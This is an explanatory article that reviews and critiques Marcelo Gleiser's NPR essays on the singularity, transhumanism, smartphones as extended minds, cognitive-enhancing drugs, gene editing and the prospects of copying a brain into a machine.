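# Marcelo Gleiser's NPR essays on AI, the singularity and transhumanism

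## The columns and Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity

Marcelo Gleiser is a Brazilian-American theoretical physicist and cosmologist at Dartmouth College. According to NPR's biography of him, he has published more than a hundred refereed articles. He has also written several books for general readers, including *The Island of Knowledge* (2014), on the limits of science. From 2009 to 2018 he wrote essays most weeks for *13.7: Cosmos & Culture*, a commentary blog run by the US public radio network NPR. A few of them discussed artificial intelligence, the merging of people with machines, and the hope that technology might end death. These are short opinion pieces, often written in response to a film, book or talk, and Gleiser explores ideas in them as often as he defends them.

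He founded the blog with the astrophysicist Adam Frank. In his farewell column of 11 April 2018, he recalled that Frank had come to Dartmouth in autumn 2009 to promote a book. During the visit, the two agreed that the public wrongly saw science as cold and cut off from culture, and Gleiser suggested a blog. They named it after the then-accepted age of the universe in billions of years. It opened on 16 December 2009 with essays by Gleiser, Frank and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. The first team also included the science writer K.C. Cole and the biologist Ursula Goodenough. The philosopher Alva Noë, the anthropologist Barbara J. King and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo joined later.

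NPR closed the blog in April 2018. NPR's public editor, Elizabeth Jensen, reported in *Shifting Opinions* (2018) that the managing editor behind the decision liked the content but had limited newsroom resources. She added that the contributors wrote about their own interests and did not coordinate with NPR's science desk. Jensen called the blog seven years old, as did Frank in *The True, The Real And The Beautiful* (2018), but it had opened more than eight years earlier. The founders took it to the online magazine Orbiter and later to the website Big Think, under the corrected name *13.8*.

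Gleiser said he had written 410 essays. At least sixteen of them, about one in twenty-five, relate to AI, the singularity or transhumanism. His website reposted columns between one and fourteen days after NPR ran them, so "by" before a date in this list means that NPR ran the column no later than that date.

- 15 November 2012: *Embracing Your Inner Robot*, after a lecture by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.
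- 2 October 2013: *Science: For Good Or Evil?*, on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the ethics of longer lives.
- February 2014: *Is Freedom Just an Illusion?*, on efforts to simulate the human brain.
- 11 June 2014: Gleiser's column on enhancement, about extending the senses, memory and lifespan.
- October 2014: *Superintelligence: Triumph or Threat?*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book.
- May 2015: *Are We to Become Gods, the Destroyers of Our World?*, on the film *Ex Machina*.
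- 16 September 2015: Gleiser's column on brain science and the hopes of someone who faces an early death.
- March 2016: *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, after the AI company DeepMind's success at the board game Go.
- By 14 June 2016: *As Science Advances, a Fear of the Future*, on what people do with their inventions.
- October 2016: *Are We Turning Into Machines?*, on life with devices switched on and off.
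- 22 March 2017: *Would You Become An Immortal Machine?*, on Mark O'Connell's book *To Be a Machine*.
- By 6 December 2017: Gleiser's column on consciousness and the Victorian physicist John Tyndall.
- January 2018: *Man As God*, for the bicentenary of *Frankenstein*.
- January 2018: *Welcome to the Age of Digital Transcendence*, on smartphones.
- 28 February 2018: *Biometric Data And The Rise Of Digital Dictatorship*, after a talk by the historian Yuval Noah Harari at Davos.
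- 7 March 2018: Gleiser's column on the film *Annihilation* and the engineering of new life forms.

The 2012 column appears to be the first of the NPR group, but Gleiser had already written about the subject elsewhere. In *Mastering Death* (2009), written for the website Edge, he speculated that by 2040 cell biology might raise the average lifespan to 125 years or more. He also imagined storing a person's memories in a database and loading them into a clone. Some of his colleagues were betting on such technology within the century, but Gleiser "seriously" doubted it.

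Several terms recur in these columns. Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond their present physical and mental limits. Mind uploading, one of the movement's larger hopes, means copying a person's mind from the brain to a computer that would then run it. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The singularity is a predicted point at which technology advances so fast that no one can forecast how human life will change. People who expect it disagree about what it will involve. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, a hostile account, lists genetic improvement, cyborgs, wholly artificial robots and digitized minds among the possibilities.

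### Kurzweil's argument and its arithmetic

Kurzweil became known for his music synthesizers and for software that reads text aloud to blind people. His 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* brought the idea of a singularity to a wide audience. On 8 November 2012 he gave a talk at Dartmouth titled "Innovation in an Era of Accelerating Technologies" (Dartmouth announcement, 2012). Gleiser was in the audience and wrote his column the following week.

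In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil begins his case by criticizing how people forecast. He contrasts an "intuitive linear" view, which assumes that progress will continue at today's pace, with a "historical exponential" view, which assumes that the pace will keep rising. On the exponential view, the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate. The figure follows if the pace doubles every decade, since ten decades at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the present pace add up to 20,460 years of progress.

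The measurable part of the argument, as Gleiser reports it, is that the processing power a dollar buys has grown exponentially. Kurzweil projects that growth forward. He predicts that computers will be powerful enough to simulate the human brain by 2029, and that within 25 years technologies will be billions of times more powerful than those of 2012. He expects the singularity in 2045, a point of no return at which people and machines integrate deeply.

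The forecast billionfold increase requires about thirty doublings (2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion), or one every ten months for the 25 years to 2037. The New Republic's *The Prophet* summarizes Gordon Moore's forecast for the number of transistors on a chip as a doubling every two years at flat or falling cost. At that rate, the increase over 25 years would be about 5,800-fold, and a billionfold increase would take until 2072.

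Gleiser's own historical example also falls short of the required speed. He notes that the biggest computers of the 1970s cost a million times more than a smartphone chip and were a thousand times less efficient, a billionfold difference per dollar. But that gain took between 33 and 42 years, depending on where in the 1970s one starts, which means a doubling every 13 to 17 months. To fit the next billion into 25 years, the doublings must come closer together than before. (Another of his illustrations is simply off. He writes that social media was practically nonexistent five years earlier, but Myspace and Facebook already had tens of millions of users in 2007.)

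Since 2012 the gap between actual gains in computing power per dollar and a doubling every ten months seems to have widened. Graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, give a rough measure. Nvidia launched its GTX 680 card in March 2012 at $499, with a peak of about 3.1 trillion standard-precision calculations a second. Its RTX 5090, launched in January 2025 at $1,999, reaches about 105 trillion. That is roughly eight and a half times as many calculations per dollar, without adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's highest figure for the newer card, which counts the very low-precision arithmetic that some AI programs can use, raises the gain to about 270 times. A doubling every ten months would have produced a gain of about 43,000 times. Two cards can't establish a trend, and another pair would give different numbers, but the shortfall is too large for the choice of cards to explain.

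### Where the dates stand

Kurzweil has kept to his predicted dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) records his repeated claim that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will multiply their "effective intelligence" a billionfold by merging with it. The same book notes that Bill Gates once ranked him as the best predictor of AI's future. It also reports that Kurzweil scored his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, though some independent estimates were much lower.

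These forecasts differ slightly from the ones Gleiser passed on. A computer powerful enough to simulate a brain is not the same as an AI with every human ability, and their prospects now differ a good deal. Nobody had simulated a human brain by late 2026, but AI systems do expert-level work in mathematics and programming. A forecast of broad human-level ability by 2029 no longer looks eccentric, though "everything" is still a demanding standard. As for 2045, a billionfold gain in computing could be measured, but "effective intelligence" has no agreed measure, so it is hard to know what would fulfill that forecast.

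Another of Kurzweil's predictions can be tested sooner. According to the student newspaper's report, *Kurzweil discusses future of tech* (2012), he told his Dartmouth audience that within 15 years science would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. The 15 years end in November 2027.

Even if the curve had held, cheaper processing would only have let people run a given program at lower cost. Someone would still have had to write the program, and a brain simulation needs a detailed description of a brain before any computer can run it. Kurzweil had an answer to part of this. At a conference in Tucson days after the Dartmouth lecture, he pointed to evidence that software was also progressing exponentially (*Ray Kurzweil on smartphones, artificial intelligence and the human brain*, 2012). Gleiser leaves that premise out of his column, and it turned out to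 matter more than the premise about computing power, which he kept. AI improved enormously in years when the price of a calculation fell fairly slowly, because companies found better methods and spent vastly more on chips.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave a different reason for caution in *The Singularity Is Far*, which is that there are vastly easier questions to settle first. This argument has lost some of its force for AI, since engineers built very capable systems without working out how the brain works. It still applies to simulating a particular brain, and to the merger of people and machines that Kurzweil puts in 2045. Even on Kurzweil's own numbers, computing and progress seem only loosely connected. If the pace of progress doubles each decade, it rises less than sixfold in the 25 years in which computing power is supposed to rise a billionfold. We can therefore infer little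 from the growth in computing power about which of the rival singularities would arrive, or whether any would.

### The black hole comparison

Gleiser, a physicist, traces Kurzweil's use of "singularity" to black holes, as does the journalist David Kushner in *When Humans & Machines Merge*. In Einstein's theory of gravity, quantities such as density become infinite at the center of a black hole, which physicists take as a sign that the theory fails there. Popular accounts tend to miss a further point Gleiser makes, that nothing in principle prevents physicists from understanding what happens near a singularity. They just lack the theoretical tools at present.

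Applied to technology, this idea is fairly modest. The singularity would be the point where present forecasting methods fail, and better ones might work further ahead. In *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, the writer Cory Doctorow prefers the phrase "black hole in history", which sounds more final. He names the novelist Vernor Vinge as the idea's most articulate spokesman in science fiction.

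The comparison has a mathematical weakness that Gleiser does not mention. *Machines of Loving Grace* explains that a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. A steady exponential has no such point. Its value is very large in 2045 and larger, but still finite, in 2046. To reach infinity in a finite time, the doubling time would have to keep shrinking. If the first doubling took ten months, the second five, and each later one half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into twenty months. The price of computing does not behave that way. Kurzweil's 2045 is therefore a threshold he chose on a smooth curve, whereas the location of a black hole's singularity follows from the equations.

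### How much of the forecast Gleiser accepts

For most of the column Gleiser keeps some distance from Kurzweil's forecast. He writes that Kurzweil "estimates", and he qualifies the hopeful reading of history with an "if". He also adds evidence from biology, such as a claim by George Church and Ed Regis that DNA could in principle store all of Wikipedia on a chip the size of a cell. He then drops the qualifications and writes that the body "will be superfluous", since a person is in essence information that a machine can duplicate. He asks whether people will become memory sticks or characters in a video game, and goes on, "If this is what's next, and odds are it is". It is odd that he calls this future beyond the singularity likely, because only a few paragraphs earlier he had written that the outcome of joining AI with synthetic biology was much harder to predict than the physics of a black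 hole.

Gleiser is plainly joking when he writes that only taxes will remain certain once death is no longer inevitable, and that people should keep backup copies of themselves somewhere safe because in the new future "we will be deleted". The jokes appear in the same paragraphs as the forecast, and readers cannot always tell them apart. Gleiser probably accepted the general forecast and was joking about the details. He is clearly serious when he briefly asks what will happen to people who cannot afford any of this technology. Kurzweil's critics still raise this concern. In *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025), a review of Kurzweil's later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Anna Sarosiek faults him for neglecting the ethical and social dilemmas of such changes.

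Gleiser's 2012 column is more receptive to Kurzweil's forecast than his other writing. In 2009 he had doubted that anyone would store and transfer memories this century. In March 2017 he called the science behind transhumanism's grand promise "decidedly elusive". By February 2018 he was objecting that Harari, like Kurzweil, treated the future as "pretty much a done deal", though no one can predict it. Throughout, he maintained that most people already feel lost without their cell phones, as if a part of themselves had gone missing, a much more ordinary observation that takes up one sentence of the 2012 column.

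## The claim that people are already transhuman

Gleiser mentioned the forgotten cell phone in passing in 2012 and made it the center of a longer argument in his column of 11 June 2014, *The Transhuman Future*. He argues that people have already begun to become something other than human, without waiting for a singularity. He opens by asking what defines a human (the body, the genome, self-awareness, compassion, the mind, or all of these). Anyone with a "purist" definition, he writes, must accept that almost no one in modern society fits it.

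Gleiser's first example is a person who takes a drug for depression or high blood pressure. He concedes that being the same person "plus the medication" is not quite a step beyond the human state. He sees a bigger change with Ritalin, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, since students take it to do better in exams. He also cites vitamins and protein powders as enhancing the body and memory. The South African sprinter Oscar Pistorius ran at the 2012 Olympics on carbon-fiber legs, and Gleiser asks what would have happened if he had won. He then says that the transhuman era is already here. He describes the phone as an extension of its owner's mental faculties, and says future implants will let people see infrared and ultraviolet light, remember more and live longer. He concludes that "we are becoming a new species."

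Much of this claim depends on a loose use of "transhuman". Gleiser starts with a dictionary definition of transhumanism as a belief, but a few paragraphs later he uses "transhuman" for a condition that taking a vitamin pill is enough to produce. A vitamin pill mostly prevents a deficiency, and Pistorius's blades replaced legs he had lost, so they would count as enhancement only if they made him faster than legs would have. The examples do show that technology has altered nearly everyone, but that has been true since people learned to cook. In Orbiter's *Do You Want to Be a Cyborg?*, a version of the column reworked in 2019 or later, Gleiser exempts "isolated communities" from the claim, although they also have fire, tools and medicines.

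### What Ritalin does for healthy people

Ritalin is a better example than vitamins, because healthy students take it to raise their abilities. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, pooled 47 placebo-controlled studies of stimulants in healthy, rested adults. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, raised overall scores by 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The gains were larger for recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, raised overall scores by only 0.12, and d-amphetamine produced no overall gain.

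Those studies mostly used short laboratory tests, and harder problems may give a different result. In the double-blind study *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 people aged 18 to 35 a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo in each of four sessions at least a week apart. Participants then had to choose the most valuable combination of items that would fit in a knapsack with a weight limit. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but on the drugs they packed slightly less value overall. On methylphenidate, they spent nearly as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones after a placebo, and each move gained them less. People who were above average on the placebo tended to drop below average on the drug.

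This was a small trial with one kind of puzzle, so it provides little evidence about a student who wants to stay awake all night. Still, the two studies together make a large mental enhancement unlikely. Another trial, *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people*, found no cognitive benefit, though some of its tests may have been too easy to reveal one. Participants did report greater wellbeing, which might help explain why the drug's reputation is better than its results justify.

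In 2014 Gleiser wrote that Ritalin "supposedly" enhances cognitive faculties, and the caution was justified. In the Orbiter version, he stated the enhancement as fact and applied "supposedly" only to the drug's help in exams.

### Whether a phone can be part of a mind

Gleiser returned to the phone more often than to any of his other examples, including at the end of his March 2017 column on immortality. *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, his answer to Edge's 2015 annual question about machines that think, begins with a commuter who has left the phone at home and is "no longer you". It adds pacemakers, hearing aids and titanium joints as evidence. Gleiser also raises a new idea about AI in the essay, asking whether the future of intelligence might lie inside human brains extended by technology. Most people instead picture an electronic brain that overtakes the human one. So far the large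 advances have come in separate machines, but people use those machines constantly, and by the standard he applies to phones he could count that use as an extension.

In *Welcome to the Age of Digital Transcendence*, his column of 23 January 2018, Gleiser (2018) compares the smartphone with the rotary telephone of his childhood. Households shared the old telephone, but people keep their smartphones to themselves and dislike others even looking at them. He suggests that each owner's collection of apps is close to unique, like a fingerprint. The phone also lets its owner be present anywhere and know almost anything, which makes the owner, "in a metaphorical sense at least, divine". Gleiser gives more space here to the drawbacks, such as narcissism and the pressure to join in or be forgotten. He still thinks that people cannot and should not go back.

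His main evidence that the phone is part of its owner is the sense of loss when it is missing. That is weak evidence, since people also feel lost without their wallets or spouses. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) offers a stronger argument, which Gleiser does not mention. It argues that a process outside the head can be part of someone's thinking if everyone would call it thinking were it to happen inside the head. One of its examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players can rotate a shape on the screen in about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, compared with about 1,000 in their heads, and they do so partly to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to count only the mental rotation as thought.

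They then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she called the fact to mind. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. They list four features that make the case convincing:

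- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts it automatically.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is there.

They regard the last of these as open to dispute.

Some uses of a phone pass this test and others fail. A calendar entry that the owner typed in and always relies on is very close to Otto's notebook. A news feed is not, since its readers have never seen most of it before and should not trust it automatically. Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail on several counts for most people. They also allowed that experience might stay inside the head even when belief does not. So the thesis supports Gleiser's claim for only a few apps, whereas he had "nearly every app" in mind.

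It also undercuts his larger conclusion. If a paper notebook can be part of a mind, minds have extended beyond heads for as long as people have written things down, so the smartphone did not begin a transhuman era. Gleiser writes in the Orbiter version that the phone is "quite different from a tool, or a pair of glasses", but he does not explain why. Clark and Chalmers's examples include simple tools such as a slide rule and a pen.

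The main objection to the extended mind comes from Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*. They accuse its supporters of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are closely connected. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are not part of the muscle, and a pencil does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because a mathematician is holding it. Adams and Aizawa propose that real thought must involve states whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook depend on convention for their meaning, but his brain states do not. Piredda (2017), who sides with Clark and Chalmers in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, notes that Adams and Aizawa accept that thought could in principle extend outside the head but deny that it actually does.

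One of their supporting arguments is out of date: they wrote that brains can process language and recognize faces while cell phones and other devices cannot, but phones now do both. Their point about meaning does not depend on this. Still, the charge of fallacy seems to fit Gleiser better than Clark and Chalmers, who argue from the role the notebook plays and set conditions it must meet. Gleiser goes straight from the claim that people depend on their phones to the claim that the phones are part of them.

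### What happens when the phone is in another room

If phones are as closely bound up with their owners as Gleiser believes, their presence or absence might affect how people think. The best-known evidence comes from *Brain Drain* (2017), by Ward, Duke and colleagues. Students left their phones on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room, then took tests of working memory and reasoning. In the first experiment, which analyzed 520 students, those whose phones were in another room did better than those with phones on the desk, but phone location explained only between one and two percent of the variation in scores. A second experiment, with 275 students, found a similar effect on working memory even when the phones were switched off, and a larger one among students who depended heavily on their phones. It found no effect on sustained attention.

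Later results have been mostly disappointing. Ruiz Pardo and Minda (2022), in *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect*, registered their plan in advance, repeated the second experiment with the same tasks and conditions, and found no difference between phone locations. Hartanto, Lua and colleagues, in *The Effect of Mere Presence of Smartphone on Cognitive Functions*, combined 33 studies and arrived at an effect of −0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Dependence on the phone made no difference either. (They report 4,368 participants, which is also the number of records their literature search turned up, so one of the two figures may be a slip.)

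Other reviews leave room for a small effect. Parry (2024), in *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, ran six meta-analyses covering 7,093 people and found a significant effect only on working memory. He warned that most of the studies were too small to settle the matter. Böttger, Poschik and Zierer (2023), in *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?*, found overall harm across 22 studies, but they counted phone use together with having a phone nearby. A silent phone on the desk probably does little or nothing to most people's thinking.

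None of this tests the extended mind directly, because the participants were not allowed to use their phones for the tasks. A fairer test would let them use their phones to answer questions about next week's appointments. The research also provides little evidence about the distress Gleiser describes. *Cellphone separation modulates the effects of working memory load* raises the possibility that being parted from a phone causes anxiety, which impairs working memory. If so, experiments that compare people with and without their phones could miss the harm a phone's presence does to memory, because the group without phones would be impaired too.

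Gleiser's answer to phone dependence is moderation. In his column of 12 October 2016, *Are We Turning Into Machines?*, he recalls Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times*, in which an assembly-line worker cannot stop making the motion of tightening screws. He asks readers to balance "power-on" life with the "power-off" life that people led for tens of thousands of years. To give up power-off life, he writes, would be to "become something we are not". This is hard to reconcile with his 2014 column, in which he said that people were already becoming something else and that "less human" might be the wrong description. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim, repeated in the 2016 column, that the phone is part of you. If that were literally true, switching the phone off would leave less of you, and there would be no reason to look for your real self in power-off life.

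### A new species, and the enhancements that exist

Biologists usually define an animal species as a group whose members can breed with one another but not, as a rule, with outsiders. Nothing Gleiser listed in 2014 as already in use changes who can breed with whom, and people do not pass on phones or artificial hips genetically. Culture can change genes in the long run, as when populations that kept dairy herds evolved the ability to digest milk in adulthood, but that took thousands of years and produced no new species. Gleiser may have meant "species" loosely. But he also wrote of "taking evolution into our own hands", and he gave no sign that he meant this as a metaphor, whereas he did give one when he called phone owners divine.

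Most of the future devices he imagined exist in 2026 only as treatments, if at all. Brain implants have let paralyzed people move a computer cursor by thinking. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that turned the attempted speech of a man with the nerve disease ALS into text with up to 97 percent accuracy. No implant on the market improves a healthy person's memory. Infrared vision has come closer to what he imagined. In 2025 a team in China described contact lenses that convert near-infrared light into visible light. Wearers could detect flashing signals but not fine detail.

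Gene editing has advanced further. Regulators in Britain and the United States approved Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, in late 2023, and in 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit designed for his own rare mutation. Both treatments change the patient's own cells in ways that children will not inherit, but edits to embryos can be passed on. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018. He had hoped to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. People who inherited edits to a few genes could still have children with people who had not.

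### Who would get them

Gleiser ends the 2014 column by hoping that whatever people become, "or some of us become", will be wise enough to handle the inequalities that will follow. He adds that *Brave New World* is not a good model. In Aldous Huxley's novel, the state manufactures people in fixed castes, whereas Gleiser mostly fears a society divided by a market in which the rich buy advantages for their children.

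He set out that fear more fully five years later in *'Hacking Darwin' explores genetic engineering*, a review for NPR dated 2 May 2019. The book, by the futurist Jamie Metzl, predicts that people will soon direct their own evolution. Gleiser thinks we have a moral duty to cure genetic diseases where possible, but doubts that anyone could confine the technology to disease, because parents want the best for their children and companies will want to sell it to them. The first buyers would be the few who already hold most of the wealth, and the result would be "superhumans coexisting with humans". He compares this with the eugenics of the early 20th century, when US authorities sterilized tens of thousands of people and the Nazis about 400,000. Gene editing would presumably be a choice rather than coerced, as the old eugenics was, but Gleiser thinks competition could make it hard to refuse.

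Casgevy's US list price of about $2.2 million per patient already gives the concern about cost some support, and Casgevy treats a serious disease, so insurers and governments have reason to pay for it. The forecast deserves more doubt than Gleiser gives it. He calls Metzl's case "firmly grounded" in what would be possible within about a decade, and he includes higher IQ among the things parents might buy. Thousands of genetic variants influence intelligence, nearly all very slightly, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo to raise it. *Pernicious Optimism and Selective Science in "Hacking Darwin"*, published in Biopolitical Times, was much harsher, calling Metzl a "technophilic inevitabilist". Gleiser had made a similar complaint about Harari and Kurzweil only a year earlier.

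He is more skeptical about the politics. He doubts that governments will agree on fair rules, since they already differ over genetically modified food and stem-cell therapies, and he asks what leader would refuse to enhance a population when rivals might gain a military advantage. He suggests persuading governments and companies that humanity does better as a single species than as separate tribes. But a government could accept that and still enhance its population for fear that its rivals would enhance theirs.

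## Whether a mind could be copied into a machine

In September 2015 the *New York Times* profiled Kim Suozzi, who died of brain cancer at 23 after arranging for a cryonics foundation to preserve her brain. She hoped that scientists might one day restore her mind. Gleiser responded on 16 September with *The Immortal Brain*. He writes that someone would have to preserve the brain without damage, slice and scan it, map its neurons and the synapses that connect them, and capture the chemical activity in those connections. The result could then go into a clone or a robot. He adds that a copy might also need information about the whole body.

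Gleiser then asks whether all this would be enough. His answer, like his other columns, mixes three questions: whether anyone can reproduce a particular brain, whether the reproduction would be conscious, and whether it would be the person who died. These need separate answers, because a machine could reproduce Kim Suozzi's brain without being conscious, or be conscious without being her.

### Preserving, slicing and scanning

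Gleiser writes that cold damages brain tissue and that the right coolant is hard to find. Coolant is easy to find, since liquid nitrogen is cheap, but it is hard to get antifreeze into the tissue before ice crystals tear it. He also describes a second method, in which heavy metals mark the neurons and plastic fills the tissue. Preservation has improved since he wrote. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation gave a prize to a team that had used a chemical fixative and antifreeze to preserve the structure of a pig's brain well enough for electron microscopes to trace the connections between neurons. The fixative kills the cells, so the method suits people who hope to be copied better than people who hope to be revived.

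For the scan, Gleiser imagines one-millimeter cubes, each cut into about 30,000 sheets roughly 33 nanometers thick. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) did almost exactly this to a single cube in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. They spent 12 days cutting a little under a cubic millimeter of a mouse's brain into 27,972 slices, which five automated electron microscopes then imaged over about six months. The resulting map, known as MICrONS, contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses.

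Gleiser says a human brain holds "millions" of such cubes, which is slightly high. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give its volume as 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimeters, or 1.0 to 1.4 million cubes. His 85 billion neurons are close to their figure of 86 billion. His "thousands of trillions" of synapses are too many, since estimates run from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Multiplying the mouse project by 1.2 million gives a rough idea of the whole job:

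| | MICrONS, about 1 mm³ | A human brain at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slices | 27,972 | about 34 billion |
| Time with five microscopes | about 6 months | about 600,000 years |
| Raw data | 2 petabytes | 2.4 zettabytes |

A zettabyte is a billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate nearly the same storage figure, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, from the size of the image points.

More microscopes would shorten the scan, but people also have to correct errors made by the software that traces neurons through the images. When researchers mapped about a cubic millimeter of human cortex in 2024, experts needed over 3.5 hours per neuron to fix the remaining errors, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that rate, correcting 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million person-years. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Google's tracing program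 PATHFINDER reduces this labor about eightyfold, which would still leave nearly two million person-years.

Gleiser notes that optimists may point to the human genome, which once seemed just as daunting to read. The fall in sequencing costs supports the comparison. Schons puts proofreading for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, and calculates that a billion-dollar human map would require a total cost of about one cent per neuron. Genome sequencing became cheaper by roughly the same factor, 100,000, in the two decades after 2001. But a failed brain scan can't be repeated, because scanning destroys the only copy, whereas a genome can be sequenced again from almost any cell. The MICrONS team worked in shifts around the clock during the cutting, ready to stop the machine if it was about to lose several slices in a row.

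### From a map to a working brain

Gleiser is right that a wiring diagram would be only part of copying a mind. He describes the brain as a "thriving hive" of chemical messengers, which a map of its structure leaves out. Electron microscope images show little about which messengers a synapse uses or which receptors receive them, and both help determine how strongly one neuron affects another.

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and scientists published its wiring diagram in 1986. Forty years later, models reproduce some of its behaviors, but no one has built a full working copy. Schons attributes this to a lack of data about what the neurons do. The best recordings cover about half of them, in immobilized worms. No one has recorded every signal from every neuron in any animal's brain.

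This is a particular problem for someone in Suozzi's position. Researchers who want to emulate an animal's brain plan to record its activity while the animal is alive, then map the brain after death and use the recordings to adjust the model. A preserved brain can be mapped, but its activity can no longer be recorded. Zanichelli and colleagues call the step from structure to function an unsolved challenge. The Carboncopies foundation describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static brain map.

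A copy would probably not need to capture the signals passing through the brain at a given moment. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients can wake with their memories intact. Long-term memory therefore seems to survive in lasting structures and molecules. Gleiser's objection is strong if it means that a copy needs molecular detail, but weaker if it means that a copy must also capture the brain's ongoing activity.

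Whether the copy needs a body is also unsettled. Zanichelli and colleagues say that only experiments can decide whether an emulation must include the whole nervous system and body. Hormones and signals from the organs do affect the brain. But a modeler could supply those signals from a simulated body, so this part of Gleiser's argument suggests that copying a mind would take more work, but not that it is impossible.

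Simulations have grown much faster than the data behind them. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simulated neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120th of natural speed. They had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. The same year, a group at Berkeley used the actual wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain and reproduced its responses to sugar, with most of the simulated brain silenced.

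Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also describes human brain simulation as a matter of "when, not if", probably a few decades away. These forecasts come from people who work in or close to the field, but the failure to complete an emulation of a worm is a good reason to prefer the later dates.

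### The government's goal for 2025

Gleiser found it heartwarming that the Obama administration had "slated" $4.5 billion for a "comprehensive, mechanistic understanding of mental function" by 2025. The money was less certain than he suggested, because advisers to the National Institutes of Health had only proposed that total in 2014, over ten years, and Congress decides such funding a year at a time.

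Scientists did not reach a deep, mechanistic understanding of the human brain by the deadline. In August 2025, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* still described it as "one of the greatest challenges of our generation". The program did pay for better tools, and in 2023 it committed $150 million to eleven projects on mapping brain connections. One of them, a $33 million Harvard-led project to map part of the mouse hippocampus, apparently lost support when NIH priorities changed in early 2025, though the work has continued.

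The word "mechanistic" troubled Gleiser, who asked why it was used. Neuroscientists generally use it for an explanation that identifies which cells and circuits cause a behavior, rather than one that only finds correlations. Using the word doesn't commit them to the view that a person is a machine.

Gleiser also wrote, in his column *Is Freedom Just an Illusion?* (26 February 2014), that Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project would try to recreate the human brain in minute detail. Blue Brain was a Swiss project that mainly modeled rodent brains, and its most significant recent model covers 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex. The Human Brain Project, a larger European program that Markram also helped found, targeted the human brain but ended in 2023 without reproducing it.

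### Whether Gleiser denies that a copy could be conscious

Gleiser doesn't say in any of these columns that computation is not experience, though people often summarize him as arguing this. In 2012, in *Embracing Your Inner Robot*, he went to the opposite extreme and half-jokingly called people "coiled information". In 2014 he called the idea of recreating consciousness from computer code a "hope". He then spent most of that column on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that people may already live in a simulation, which requires simulated people to be conscious. In May 2015, writing about *Ex Machina*, he was willing to imagine a conscious machine.

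*The Immortal Brain* comes closest to an argument against copying consciousness, and it is an argument from ignorance. Gleiser writes that no one knows whether a reconstructed brain would be enough, because no one understands how brains produce minds. He adds that the difficulty has nothing to do with souls or with going beyond materialism. His reasoning then goes astray, because he gives technical reasons for doubt just after setting technical challenges aside as no barrier in principle. He writes that a television would be easy to rebuild because only electrons flow through it, whereas a brain has chemical reactions at its synapses, distant parts that work together, and connections with the body. These make a brain harder to copy, but they give no reason to think a successful copy would feel nothing.

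In his April 2017 essay *Is Neuroscience Rediscovering The Soul?*, Gleiser is still undecided about whether a mind could be copied. He proposes a modern definition of the soul as the unique pattern of connections and chemical flows that joins a person's brain and body. He asks whether all this can "be reduced to information" and moved elsewhere, and reports that some people think this is imminent while others think it is impossible.

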